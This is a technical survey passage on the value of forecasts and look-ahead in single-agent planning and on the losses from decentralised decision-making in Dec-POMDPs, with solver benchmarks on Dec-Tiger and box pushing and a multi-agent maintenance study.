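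A forecast has value only if it changes the decision. Without a forecast the agent would wait, so a forecast of 4 does not change its decision. A forecast of 1 should change the decision only if 4 − 3q is below 2, so q must exceed 2/3. Improving the forecast's accuracy from 0.5 to 2/3 therefore does not help this agent. A forecast that is right less than a third of the time is useful again, because the agent can do the opposite of what it suggests. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) cites earlier work on general conditions under which the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. The threshold is lower when the options are closer in expected value. If the agent could sell now for 2.5, it would be indifferent without a forecast, and any q above 0.5 would help.

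The harm comes from misjudging q. An agent that knows q is 0.6 treats a forecast of 1 as a 60 per cent chance of a price of 1 and still waits. An agent that wrongly believes q is 0.9 sells and earns 2.4 on average instead of 2.5.

A forecast changes the order of two operations. Without one, the agent averages each action's payoff over the prices and then picks the better action, which gives max(2, 2.5) = 2.5. With a perfect forecast, it picks the better action for each price and then averages, which gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the maxima is never below the maximum of the averages. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions*, call the total gain from changing the order at every step the Bellman–Jensen gap.

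### Seeing one step ahead

Look-ahead can be worth much more if the agent can wait for a good opportunity. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (Merlis, 2024) describes an agent that can, at each step, wait or try one of several actions, each with a small chance of a reward of 1. Once it tries an action, no more rewards are available. With ten steps, ten such actions and a 1 per cent chance for each, an agent that chooses blindly earns 0.01 on average. An agent that sees each step's rewards before choosing can wait until one of them is 1. It sees 100 chances, so it succeeds 63 per cent of the time.

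Seeing the next state can help even more. In another of Merlis's examples, an agent must move along a chain to reach a reward. Suppose the chain has ten links and the agent has 20 steps. At each link, nine actions each lead forward with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a dead end, while a tenth keeps the agent in place. Without seeing the outcomes in advance, the agent has one chance in ten billion of crossing the chain. If it sees them, it can stay in place until some action leads forward, and it crosses about 90 per cent of the time.

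A planner could add what the agent sees to the state, but ten actions with two possible rewards each would turn every state into 1,024 states. Merlis instead defines a state's value as the average before the agent looks ahead. For discounted rewards and look-ahead at transitions, the equation is

V(s) = E[ maxₐ { r(s, a) + γ · V(s′ₐ) } ]

where s′ₐ is the state that action a would lead to, which the agent sees before acting. The number of values to compute is the same as in an ordinary MDP.

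An agent that does not know the environment must learn how outcomes vary, not just their averages. In the prize example, an agent that knew only that each action yields an average reward of 0.01 would see no reason to wait. Merlis's learning algorithm therefore plans with the outcomes it has recorded. Its total shortfall against the best look-ahead policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes (up to logarithmic factors), so the shortfall per episode tends to zero. An agent that ignores useful look-ahead falls short by a fixed amount in every episode.

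### Why two steps are much harder

Pla and colleagues proved that exact planning with perfect one-step look-ahead takes polynomial time. The difficulty is that, with S states and A actions, the planner must average the value of the best action over Sᴬ possible combinations of next states. Their method ranks all pairs of an action and a next state from best to worst, so the agent's best option is the highest-ranked pair that occurs. Because the outcomes of different actions are independent, the probability that a given pair is the best is easy to compute, and a linear program then finds the optimal plan.

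With two or more steps of look-ahead, exact planning is NP-hard. The agent uses what it sees early to choose where to go, and it still has that information when it arrives. In Merlis's example, a state's reward is 1 with probability p. An agent that sees two steps ahead and goes to that state only when the reward is 1 always receives 1 there. The state's value depends on why the agent came, so the planner cannot give it a single number.

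The hardness proof turns this into a selection problem. At the start, the agent can wait or go. If it goes, it gets k options drawn at random from a longer list and sees their payoffs before choosing one. If it waits, it gets a new draw. Two-step look-ahead shows it which options are on offer before it decides whether to wait, but not their payoffs. To know which draw is worth waiting for, it needs the set of k options with the largest expected maximum payoff, and finding that set is NP-hard.

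Ranking the options by average payoff does not work. Suppose one option pays 5 for certain, another pays 4 for certain, and a third pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing. The third has the lowest average. But an agent that sees the payoffs before choosing one option expects 6.5 when it has the first and third to choose from, and only 5 when it has the first and second.

This proof needs a discount factor very close to 1, so that waiting barely reduces the value of later rewards. In September 2026, Pla and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-hard for every fixed rational discount factor, including those below 0.5, where they had earlier suggested the hardness might vanish. The new construction gives the agent a small reward for waiting, which exactly offsets the discount.

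The proofs use forecasts of what the agent's own actions would lead to. Planning is easier when the forecasts are of an exogenous variable with a limited number of values, because the planner can add them to the state. In the wind-farm model, adding exact forecasts of price and wind for the next two steps increases the number of states from 2,100 to 21 million. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps forecast, K, but for a fixed K it is polynomial in the size of the problem.

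### Shortcuts and near-optimal plans

System builders often avoid exact planning by having the agent look K steps ahead, act on what it sees for K steps, and then look again. Merlis shows that this can fail badly. Suppose an agent can see six steps ahead. After one step along a corridor, it enters a tree, where it chooses among ten branches six times. Each of the million endings gives a reward of 1 with a probability of one in a million.

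An agent that looks ahead from the root of the tree sees every ending and finds a reward 63 per cent of the time. An agent that acts in fixed batches of six steps looks one step before the rewards come into view, and when its next batch starts, it can reach only ten endings. The best fixed batch length is four steps, and an agent using it finds a reward only 0.1 per cent of the time.

Model predictive control with real forecasts avoids this because the agent looks again at every step. It is optimal in some settings, such as linear systems with quadratic costs and independent random disturbances. But the controller needs an estimate of the reward beyond its look-ahead, and planners normally calculate one by working backwards from the future. Suppose an agent must choose between a corridor and a tree of branching paths before the rewards come into view. The end of the corridor and one of the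 tree's endings can have identical futures, but the tree's ending is worth more because the agent will see all the endings before it commits to one. A backward calculation gives both the same value, so the agent may take the corridor.

To fix this, Merlis lets the length of each batch depend on the state. In the example, the agent would look one step ahead in the corridor and six at the root. The agent uses up each batch before looking again, so old information does not distort the value of the next state. Dynamic programming can therefore find the best policy of this type.

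Pla and colleagues instead approximate the best policy that uses a new forecast at every step. Their planner draws N random tables, each listing a next state for every state and action, and assumes that every future step will use one of them. This gives a finite MDP with S·Nᴷ states, which the planner solves in advance. When the agent acts, it plans backwards through the K real tables it can see. After K steps it will have used all of those tables, so the precomputed values apply from there.

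For fixed K, the method comes within any chosen margin of the optimum in polynomial time, with high probability. However, the guarantee requires an impractically large N. With ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9, K = 2 and a permitted loss of 10 per cent of the largest possible total, N is around 60 million before logarithmic factors. In a wind-farm simulation, eight tables were enough to beat earlier methods.

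### Bounds for forecasts that contain errors

In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study forecasts that arrive every K steps and give probabilities for the next states. Between forecasts, the agent sees the current state before each action. In their earlier paper, the agent had to commit to all K actions at once, which lowers performance and makes planning harder.

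| When forecasts arrive and how the agent acts | Exact planning |
|---|---|
| Every step, K = 1 | Polynomial time |
| Every step, K ≥ 2 | NP-hard |
| Every K steps, with all K actions fixed in advance | NP-complete |
| Every K steps, with each action chosen after seeing the state | Polynomial time for each forecast |

The last arrangement is easy to plan for because the forecast does not change within a block. The planner works backwards from the end of the block, as in an ordinary MDP, and averages over forecasts only at the start.

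Lu and colleagues compare this agent with an oracle that knows the entire future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's loss is at most

γᴷ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)² + ω/(1 − γᴷ)

The first term is the loss from seeing only K steps ahead, and it equals the largest possible total reward after those steps. Unlike the truncation error of a past window, it shrinks as K grows without any condition on how the environment mixes or what the sensors reveal.

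The second term is the loss from forecast error. Here ε is an upper limit on the average error at each step of the forecast. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the forecast probabilities and what actually happens, taken for the worst state and action. A yes-or-no forecast that is right with probability q has an average error of 4q(1 − q), or 0.36 for q = 0.9. The term has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) because a mistake can affect all later rewards, and a second because the agent can make a mistake at every step.

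The third term covers actions the forecast leaves out, and ω is the most that the missing information could be worth in one block. It is zero if the forecast covers every action.

The table gives the bound for γ = 0.9 and a yes-or-no forecast that covers all actions. No agent can lose more than 10.

| Forecast horizon K | Perfect forecast | Right 99.9% of the time | Right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
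| 1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

A longer horizon reduces only the first term. At 99 per cent accuracy, the error term alone is 3.6 for any horizon, and at 90 per cent the bound is useless.

Distant forecasts are usually less accurate than near ones. The error term then depends on a weighted average of the errors, in which the earliest steps count most. If the error is 0.005 at the first step and grows by 0.005 at each later one, the bound reaches its minimum of 4.3 at K = 29 and rises to 4.5 for very long horizons. So beyond some point extra forecasts no longer improve the guarantee, and they weaken it only slightly.

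Lu and colleagues prove matching lower bounds, so in general neither of the first two terms can be improved by more than a constant factor. For the horizon term, they construct a problem in which the agent must choose between two branches, but the information about which is better lies one step beyond its forecast. For the forecast-error term, they give the agent a safe action and a risky one that look almost equally good under the imperfect forecast. The energy seller with a current price of 2.5 is in the same position, since any improvement in the forecast raises its earnings.

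The bound compares the agent with an oracle in the worst case, so it does not measure how much the agent gains from having a forecast. In the example with a current price of 2, a forecast with q = 0.6 adds nothing, and one with q = 0.9 captures 70 per cent of the possible gain.

The bound also depends on calibration, meaning that the forecast probabilities match the true transition probabilities on average. Taking a calibrated forecast at face value cannot mislead an agent the way overestimating q misled the seller. Lu and colleagues also assume that forecasts for different blocks are independent, although real weather persists from one day to the next. They leave correlated forecasts to future work.

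Even with good forecasts, a longer block is not always better. With K = 3 a new forecast arrives at step 3, but with K = 4 the agent must still use the old one at that step. The best policy that receives a new forecast at every step does at least as well with a longer forecast, because the longer forecast contains everything in the shorter one.

Forecasts can also reduce the data an agent needs for learning. The agent must learn transition probabilities from experience only for actions that the forecasts do not cover. It must also learn how informative the forecasts usually are, but this affects only its estimates of rewards after the current block, because it sees the current forecast directly. With γ = 0.9 and K = 10, learning a good policy takes about an eighth as many sample forecasts as estimating the policy's value to the same accuracy.

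### Which steps fail for a team

All these results are for a single agent that sees the current state exactly. They rely on a value for each state, to which the planner adds the forecast. A member of a Dec-POMDP team has no such value, because its expected return also depends on its partners' observations.

The gain from a forecast comes from choosing the best action once the forecast is known. A team can do the same only if its members have the same forecast. Suppose two agents own the stored energy and can sell it only together. If both sell now the team earns 2, if both wait it earns the later price, and if they disagree it earns nothing. With a shared forecast, the earnings are the same as for one agent. If each agent has its own forecast, with independent errors, and follows it, the team earns on average

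3q² + 1.5(1 − q)²

With q = 0.9, separate forecasts give about 2.45, compared with 2.85 for a shared forecast and 2.5 for waiting blindly. Separate forecasts improve on waiting only if q exceeds about 0.91, whereas the threshold for a single agent is 2/3. A planner who designs both policies would have the agents ignore less accurate forecasts, so the extra information does not harm a well-planned team. But if each agent applies the single-agent rule, the two do worse than they would without forecasts whenever q is between 2/3 and about 0.91.

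The proofs also assume fixed transition probabilities. Each agent's environment includes its partners, so these probabilities change whenever a partner's policy changes. A forecast calibrated for the old policies may then be wrong on average.

The polynomial-time results also fail. Even optimising a single decision by two separated agents is NP-hard, and a Dec-POMDP is the special case in which the team's forecasts contain no information. If every agent sees the same state and receives the same forecasts, the team can act as one agent and the single-agent theory still applies, though the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

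When agents have separate rewards, a forecast can also make all of them worse off on average. Suppose the sun will shine tomorrow on only one of two microgrids, each equally likely, and the sunny one will produce 4 units of energy while the other produces none. Each values x units at √x, because the first units meet its most urgent needs. If neither knows which will be sunny, both gain by agreeing to share the energy equally, since each then gets a value of √2, or about 1.41, instead of an average of 1. If a perfect public forecast arrives before they agree, the sunny one will refuse to share, and each gets an average of only 1.

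*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that researchers have constructed many games in which players prefer less information. Extra information cannot hurt a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that this argument fails in games because the other players' equilibrium behaviour changes too. For teams with a shared reward, the same paper extends Blackwell's ordering to any number of agents by allowing the noise in the agents' garbled signals to be correlated.

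*Decentralized Online Convex Optimization in Networked Systems* (2022) studies forecast horizons in a more restricted multi-agent problem, where agents on a network have convex costs and each agent's choices affect its neighbours and its own later costs. Each agent has exact forecasts for a fixed number of steps and can communicate with agents up to a fixed distance away. The ratio of the team's total cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight exceeds 1 by two terms, one that shrinks exponentially as the forecasts get longer and another that does so as the communication distance grows. A matching lower bound proves that no algorithm can bring the ratio close to 1 unless both increase, so agents that can communicate only with near neighbours cannot in general reach the best possible cost by looking further ahead.

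## Experiments that measure the loss against a known optimum

The theoretical bounds on windows and forecasts cover worst cases, and in simple examples they greatly overstate the loss. On a small enough problem, researchers can measure the loss directly by computing the value of the best joint policy and subtracting the value of the policy the agents follow. If the optimal value is too hard to compute, they can subtract from a proven upper bound on it instead, which gives an upper limit on the loss.

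### Building policies from the last step

A local policy can be written as a tree that starts with an action and has a branch for each observation the agent might then receive. Each branch leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* describes how dynamic programming builds these trees from the last step backwards. With one step left, a tree is a single action, so each agent in Dec-Tiger has three trees. To go back one step, the planner combines every first action with every way of attaching the existing trees to its branches. This gives each agent 27 trees for two steps, 2,187 for three and 14,348,907 for four.

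At each stage the planner discards trees it will never need. It calculates each tree's expected reward for every combination of state and partner's tree, then drops the tree if some other tree always does at least as well, whatever probabilities the agent gives to those combinations. Dropping one agent's trees leaves its partner with fewer possibilities to consider, which may make some of the partner's trees unnecessary too. In Dec-Tiger with one step left, all three trees survive. Opening a door is best if the partner is about to open the same one, and listening is best if the partner is listening and the tiger could equally well be behind either door.

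Because the method works backwards, it has no information about which situations the team will reach, so it keeps many trees that help only in situations a good policy would avoid.

### Searching from the first step

Multi-agent A* (MAA*) works forwards from the first step. It keeps a list of partial policies, which specify the agents' actions only for the early steps. Each one's score is the expected reward for the steps already fixed plus an optimistic estimate for the rest. The algorithm repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial policy. When a complete policy reaches the top of the list, the search can stop, because no other entry could beat it even on an optimistic estimate.

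The search is fast only if the estimates are close to the true values. The simplest estimate assumes that all agents will see the state from now on, which in Dec-Tiger means 20 points at every step. Over six steps it gives 120, while the optimum is 10.38, so it rules out almost nothing. A tighter estimate assumes that the agents will share what they hear but will not see the tiger. Over three steps it gives 13.02, while the simplest estimate gives 60 and the optimum is 5.19.

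Extending a partial policy also takes a lot of computation. At the last of six steps, each agent in Dec-Tiger has 32 possible histories, so there are 3⁶⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁰, ways to fill in that step. An exact solver that Koops and others published in 2023 chooses an action for one history at a time. Each choice has only three options, but the search has to make 126 of them in a row to complete a six-step policy.

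### Merging histories

Solvers can also reduce the number of histories by merging equivalent ones. Two histories of one agent are equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' histories. The agent can then take the same action after both without loss. In Dec-Tiger, hearing "left, right" is equivalent to hearing "right, left" if both agents have only listened. After five rounds of listening, an agent's 32 histories merge into six groups, one for each number of "left" sounds.

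### One planner for the whole team

Another family of exact solvers replaces the team with a single planner. This planner is the coordinator from the theory of shared information when the agents share nothing. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and a faster version of it.

The planner tracks a probability for every combination of state and joint history. After one round of listening in Dec-Tiger there are eight such combinations. For example, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both agents heard "left" is 0.36, and the probability that it is on the left and only agent 1 heard correctly is 0.06. The current distribution and the rules the planner chooses for the agents fully determine the next distribution, so the team's problem becomes a deterministic one whose state is the distribution. The optimal value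 is a convex, piecewise linear function of the distribution, so a calculation at one distribution gives information about others.

The distribution and the number of rules both grow quickly. After two rounds of listening, each agent has four histories and so 81 possible rules, giving 6,561 pairs. Peralez and colleagues have the planner choose agent 1's rule and then agent 2's, although the agents still act at the same time. For any one linear piece of the value function, the planner can then find the best action for each of an agent's histories separately. This reduces the computation per planning step from doubly exponential to polynomial, but requires more steps. In their experiments, the new version outperformed earlier near-optimal solvers on problems with two agents and with many.

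### How far exact solvers get

Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, ran several solvers on standard two-agent problems. The table shows the longest tested horizon at which a policy's value and a proven upper bound agreed to the reported precision.

| Problem | Longest horizon solved | Optimal value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 4 | 98.59 | 5 seconds |
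| Meeting on a grid | 7 | 4.474 | 56 seconds |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 24.32 | 6 seconds |
| Dec-Tiger | 15 | 25.95 | 30 minutes |
| Broadcast channel | 2,000 | 1,810.13 | 83 seconds |
| Recycling robots | 2,000 | 6,154.94 | 218 seconds |

The solvers received the value of a good policy in advance, which can halve the running time. Even so, the 2023 solver took 5 seconds for nine steps of Dec-Tiger and 349 seconds for ten.

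Merging equivalent windows explains much of the difference between the problems. In the broadcast problem, an agent that remembers its last three observations has eight possible windows, and all eight are equivalent under a good ten-step policy. The windows merge into two groups for the recycling robots, and all eight stay distinct in Dec-Tiger.

Results reported as near-optimal still need checking. The FB-HSVI solver, which uses the single-planner method, should stop within 0.01 of the optimum, and its reported value for ten steps of box pushing is 223.74. Koops and colleagues found a policy with a value of 224.28, which is 0.54 higher, and confirmed the values of their policies with separate code.

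### Counting policies in large teams

Counting how many interchangeable agents take each action makes the model smaller but the policy space larger. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, published in August 2026, instead counts how many agents follow each policy tree. Two actions and two observations give eight possible two-step trees. Twelve agents can choose among these trees in 8¹² (about 69 billion) ways, which produce only 50,388 different sets of counts.

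Dynamic programming then works as before, except that it calculates a tree's value against each possible count of the other agents' trees. The paper proves that the result is the same as for the original problem, and that the running time is polynomial in the number of agents if the horizon and the numbers of actions, observations and groups of interchangeable agents are fixed.

The exponent of that polynomial contains the number of trees, which still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Counting also does little for small teams. In Dec-Tiger with three steps, it reduces the number of joint policies from 4.8 million to 2.4 million, and according to the paper, the overhead outweighs the benefit unless the team is large.

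### Searching over windows

Koops and colleagues wanted good policies for horizons too long for exact solvers, so they let each agent use only its last m observations and the step number, without its past actions.

They merge windows as an exact solver merges histories, but under a stricter condition. Suppose m = 2 and both agents in Dec-Tiger have only listened. The windows "left, right" and "right, left" each give a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If an agent then hears "left", it forgets the oldest sound, and the windows become "right, left" and "left, left", which give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.97. The order matters because it determines which sound the agent forgets first.

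Two windows can merge only if the observations in which they differ are irrelevant. The algorithm finds the most recent part that the two have in common. It merges them if every window ending in that part implies the same probabilities for the state and for the other agents' windows, and if this remains true as the oldest observations drop out. Koops and colleagues prove that the best policy after merging is as good as the best policy that uses the full window. In one grid problem, there are 729 windows of length three, but only 111 can occur under a good policy, and merging reduces these to nine.

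An optional second rule, which does lose information, also merges windows whose common recent part has a probability below a threshold set by the user. On the Mars problem with 100 steps, the rule raised the value found from 234.06 to 243.97, because the smaller search space made good policies easier to find.

The search is a cut-down version of MAA*, with a budget of L partial policies for each step of the horizon. With L = 1,000 and 100 steps, it expands at most 100,000. After the first 50,000, it discards any partial policy that does not yet cover the first 50 steps. This guarantees a complete policy, but not an optimal one. Its estimates are also crude, because it looks one to three steps ahead and then assumes either that the agents will see the state or that they will earn the maximum reward at every later step.

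The table shows the best values Koops and colleagues found in Dec-Tiger for each window length.

| Horizon | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | Optimum or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −10.68 | 10.38 | 10.38 | 10.38 |
| 8 | −14.68 | 7.25 | 8.36 | 12.22 |
| 10 | −18.68 | 13.57 | 15.18 | 15.18 |
| 15 | −27.55 | 25.95 | 25.95 | 25.95 |
| 20 | −38.68 | 28.01 | 29.12 | at most 38.28 |
| 50 | −98.68 | 79.92 | 81.03 | at most 101.32 |
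| 100 | −198.68 | 169.30 | 170.91 | at most 206.44 |

With a window of one sound, the team does little better than if it always listened. With a window of two, it matches the optimum at 6 and 15 steps. The optimal values at those lengths are exact multiples of 5.19, the value of the best three-step plan, so the agents can achieve them by repeating that plan and forgetting everything between repetitions.

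Eight steps do not divide evenly into threes, but a three-step plan followed by the best five-step plan achieves the optimum of 12.22. The five-step plan is to listen four times and open a door if at least three of the four sounds agree. It is worth 7.03 and needs a window of four.

Part of the loss with m = 3 comes from the search. The best four-step plan uses three sounds and is worth 4.80, so playing it twice earns 9.61 over eight steps, but the search found a policy worth only 8.36. The choice of estimate has an even larger effect. At 100 steps and m = 3, the search found a policy worth 170.91 with the maximum-reward estimate and one worth 15.43 with an estimate that assumes the agents will see the state. Every policy for m = 2 is also available for m = 3, so the lower value is due entirely to the search.

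Koops and colleagues note that better policies with m = 4 exist at 50 steps, but that their search could not find them because the space is so large. For instance, fifteen three-step plans and one five-step plan earn 84.89. The loss from using a window of three at this horizon is unknown, because the upper bound is well above the value of any policy found so far.

The other problems show different patterns.

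| Problem | Horizon | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | Optimum or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Meeting on a grid | 7 | 4.319 | 4.471 | 4.474 | 4.474 |
| Box pushing | 10 | 218.32 | 219.12 | 224.28 | at most 224.51 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 1,905.81 | 1,993.41 | 2,433.51 | at most 2,453.43 |
| Mars rovers | 10 | 23.58 | 26.31 | 26.31 | at most 26.32 |
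| Mars rovers | 50 | 116.35 | 122.56 | 117.33 | at most 132.82 |

In the recycling robots problem, the robots need only their latest observation. In box pushing with 100 steps, a window of three observations comes within 1 per cent of the upper bound, and the search took about a minute. On the Mars problem with 50 steps, the longer window gives a worse result because the search has more policies to cover. FB-HSVI did better than either window there, with 128.95.

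All but one of the "at most" bounds in the two tables come from the 2023 solver. The exception is box pushing over 100 steps, because the solver cannot handle more than 10 steps of that problem. Koops and colleagues instead derived the bound from a relaxed problem in which the agents learn the true state every few steps. This works well for box pushing, but in Dec-Tiger the true state is the one thing the agents need to know, so the bound is much looser. For 100 steps of Dec-Tiger it is 437, compared with 206.44 from the 2023 solver.

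### Larger problems without randomness

In some tasks, chance affects only the starting state. For example, a robot may not know which roads are blocked, but its moves always succeed and it can always tell whether an adjacent road is open. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for teams facing such tasks.

Like Nair and colleagues' method, the solver improves one agent's policy at a time, so both can stop at an equilibrium that is not the best joint policy. Each policy is a machine with a limited number of memory states. You et al. prove that if the other agents' machines are deterministic, the remaining agent's problem is too. Its observations can then only rule out possible states, and a specialised single-agent solver can use this.

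The experiments use two tasks. In the first, two agents cross a road network where some roads may be blocked, and in the second, two agents find and deliver boxes. An exact MAA* solver ran out of memory on the smallest road network, which has about 2,600 states, even for ten steps. The optimum is therefore unknown, but the team cannot earn more than 1,000, because each agent receives 500 for reaching its goal and loses reward for travelling.

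On the smallest network, the new solver reached a value of 912.71 in 1.8 seconds, while an older solver that also looks for an equilibrium reached 918.37 in 24 seconds. On a network with more than 10 million states, the older solver could not run. The new solver reached 873.16 in 28 minutes, and the best of the other methods reached 531.13 in 69 minutes. The new solver's policy for this larger network is within 13 per cent of the optimum, and probably closer, because the upper bound used to estimate the gap ignores travel costs and discounting.

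### The price of decentralisation in maintenance

*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a team loses because its members decide separately. The system has four components, each of which can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed. At every step, one agent per component chooses to do nothing, inspect or repair. Inspections can give wrong readings. Repairs cost 30 to 90, inspections cost 3 to 8, and any intervention adds a fixed charge of 4. A system failure costs 750.

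The experiments varied how many of its four components the system needs in order to work, from all four to any one. When it needs fewer, the system is more redundant, because more components can fail without stopping it.

Each agent receives an exact belief about its own component, calculated from its full history. Because the components deteriorate independently, this belief contains everything the agent's own observations reveal about its component. The measured loss therefore comes from separate decisions and imperfect learning, not from a short observation window.

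The baseline is a single planner who sees every inspection result. Bhustali and colleagues computed its policy with SARSOP, a solver that approximates the value of a POMDP at the beliefs an optimal policy is likely to reach. SARSOP also gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost, but these had not met when it stopped after 48 hours. When the system needs only one working component, the baseline policy costs 50.41 and the lower bound is 43.67, so the baseline could be up to 15 per cent above the optimum.

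Bhustali and colleagues trained nine learning algorithms ten times each. DDQN and JAC learn one controller that chooses all four actions together. DCMAC shows every agent all the beliefs but chooses each action separately. The other six give each agent only its own belief when it acts, and all of these except IAC-PS and IPPO-PS use shared information in training. The table gives the extra cost over the baseline for the best run of each algorithm and the best simple schedule of inspections and repairs.

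| Method | All four needed | Three needed | Two needed | Any one suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 0.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| JAC | 0.3% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| DCMAC | 0.3% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% |
| IACC-PS | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| MAPPO-PS | 0.1% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| QMIX-PS | 0.0% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 12.5% |
| VDN-PS | −0.1% | 1.8% | 7.5% | 15.4% |
| IAC-PS | 1.2% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 14.9% |
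| IPPO-PS | 0.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Best simple schedule | 22.1% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 39.2% |

Bhustali and colleagues report that the mean gap of the decentralised methods rises from 0.3 per cent when the system needs all four components to 10.3 per cent when it needs only one, or 10.9 per cent if DCMAC is excluded. The percentages rise partly because a redundant system costs less to run. In absolute terms, the mean extra cost is 2.0 when the system needs all four components, 6.6 for three, 7.8 for two and 5.2 for one. The trend also appeared in systems of two and three components, and with a smaller failure penalty.

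The figures are for the best of ten runs, and some runs did much worse. When any one component was enough, two of the ten IAC-PS runs ended with costs of about 222, more than four times the baseline.

The best decentralised policy costs 6.3 per cent more than the baseline, so making decisions separately need not add more than that. Some of the loss clearly comes from learning. DCMAC's agents have the same information as the central planner, and each could in principle work out its own part of the planner's policy, yet they did slightly worse than the IACC-PS agents, which see only their own components.

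### Why redundancy makes coordination harder

If all the components are needed, each agent can simply repair its component whenever it is in bad condition. If some components are redundant, a repair may waste money, depending on the condition of the other components and on what their agents are about to do.

Bhustali and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision about two failed components. They use the costs of the first two components in their system, so the repairs cost 50 and 30, and a failure of the two-component system costs 240.

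| Who repairs | Cost if both components are needed | Cost if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 240 | 240 |
| Only agent 1 | 290 | 50 |
| Only agent 2 | 270 | 30 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

VDN-PS represents the team's value as a sum of one term per agent. In this example, each agent's term reflects the average result of its action over both of its partner's actions. If both components are needed, agent 1's average cost is 185 if it repairs and 255 if it does nothing. If one is enough, the averages are 65 and 135. The difference is 70 in both cases, and the same calculation gives 90 for agent 2, so both agents repair in both systems. This is optimal if both components are needed, but it costs 80 instead of 30 if one is enough. QMIX-PS combines the terms more flexibly, but it requires each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever its partner does, so it cannot represent a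 repair that is valuable only if the partner does nothing.

The other algorithms do not have this restriction, but they still have to determine which agents will act. When any one of the four components suffices, the central planner maintains the first two and lets the other two, which are more expensive, fail. The best DCMAC policy maintains only the second. The best IACC-PS policy repairs each of the first two components every five steps, at staggered times, and never inspects them. Its agents do not observe the time, but without inspections their beliefs change in a fixed way after each repair, so the beliefs serve as a clock.

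Coordination can fail even when nothing is hidden. The same algorithms played 25 rounds of a game in which two agents each pick one of three actions. The best pair of actions earns 11 a round, but the team loses 30 if one agent switches to a certain other action. DDQN and JAC reliably earned the maximum total of 275. DCMAC always chose a safer pair worth 7 a round, for a total of 175, and IACC-PS often did the same.

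### From small problems to large ones

Bhustali and colleagues stopped at four components because SARSOP could not produce a near-optimal baseline for more. At that size a single learned controller still works, and it came within 1 per cent of the baseline in the most redundant system, so there is no need to decentralise. Separate agents become necessary in systems with too many components for one controller, where nobody can compute the baseline. Bhustali and colleagues leave open how large the loss from decentralising is in such systems.

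Extrapolating from short horizons can also mislead. With m = 2, the best policy found for box pushing is 2.4 per cent below the upper bound at 10 steps and 19 per cent below it at 100. A designer who tested that window only at 10 steps would have seen little reason to lengthen it.

The ranking of methods also changes with size. On You and colleagues' smallest road network, a solver that plans by random simulation came within about 4 per cent of their new solver. On the largest, it earned 39 per cent less. Learning algorithms that earned 809 and 850 on the smallest network earned 253 and 456 on the largest. Without a known optimum, researchers can rank these policies but cannot measure how much each one loses.

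## Ablation and noise tests of learned policies

Researchers can find out which parts of a policy matter by changing one thing and comparing the results. They can do this even when a problem is too large for an exact solver, because the comparison does not require a known optimum. In an ablation, they remove a component, such as the agents' memory, and measure how much reward the team loses. In a noise test, they corrupt, delay or withhold what the agents observe.

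### Training together and acting apart

Most of the policies in these tests come from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error in a simulator. The usual scheme is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm can use anything in the simulator, including the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own information. In MAPPO, for example, each agent has an actor, a neural network that chooses actions from local observations. The actors learn from a critic, a network that estimates future reward from all the information in the simulator and is discarded after training. IPPO, a simpler related algorithm, gives each agent its own critic.

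An actor can remember the past in two main ways. A stacked window joins the last m observations into one long input. With 26 numbers per observation, as in one of the simulated football tasks below, a 64-step window gives the network 1,664 inputs. The window keeps past readings unchanged but drops each one at a fixed age. A recurrent network keeps a list of fixed length, often 64 or 128 numbers, and updates it at every step from the old list and the new observation. It has no cut-off, so in Dec-Tiger it could keep a running count of sounds, but it has to learn what to keep and may fail to.

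*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) uses Dec-Tiger to show that access to the true state in training can also mislead a team. Suppose the tiger is behind the right door and the two agents have each listened once and heard opposite sounds. A critic given the tiger's position values opening the left door together at +20. But the agents' own evidence cancels out, so opening either door together has an expected reward of −15, and they should listen again.

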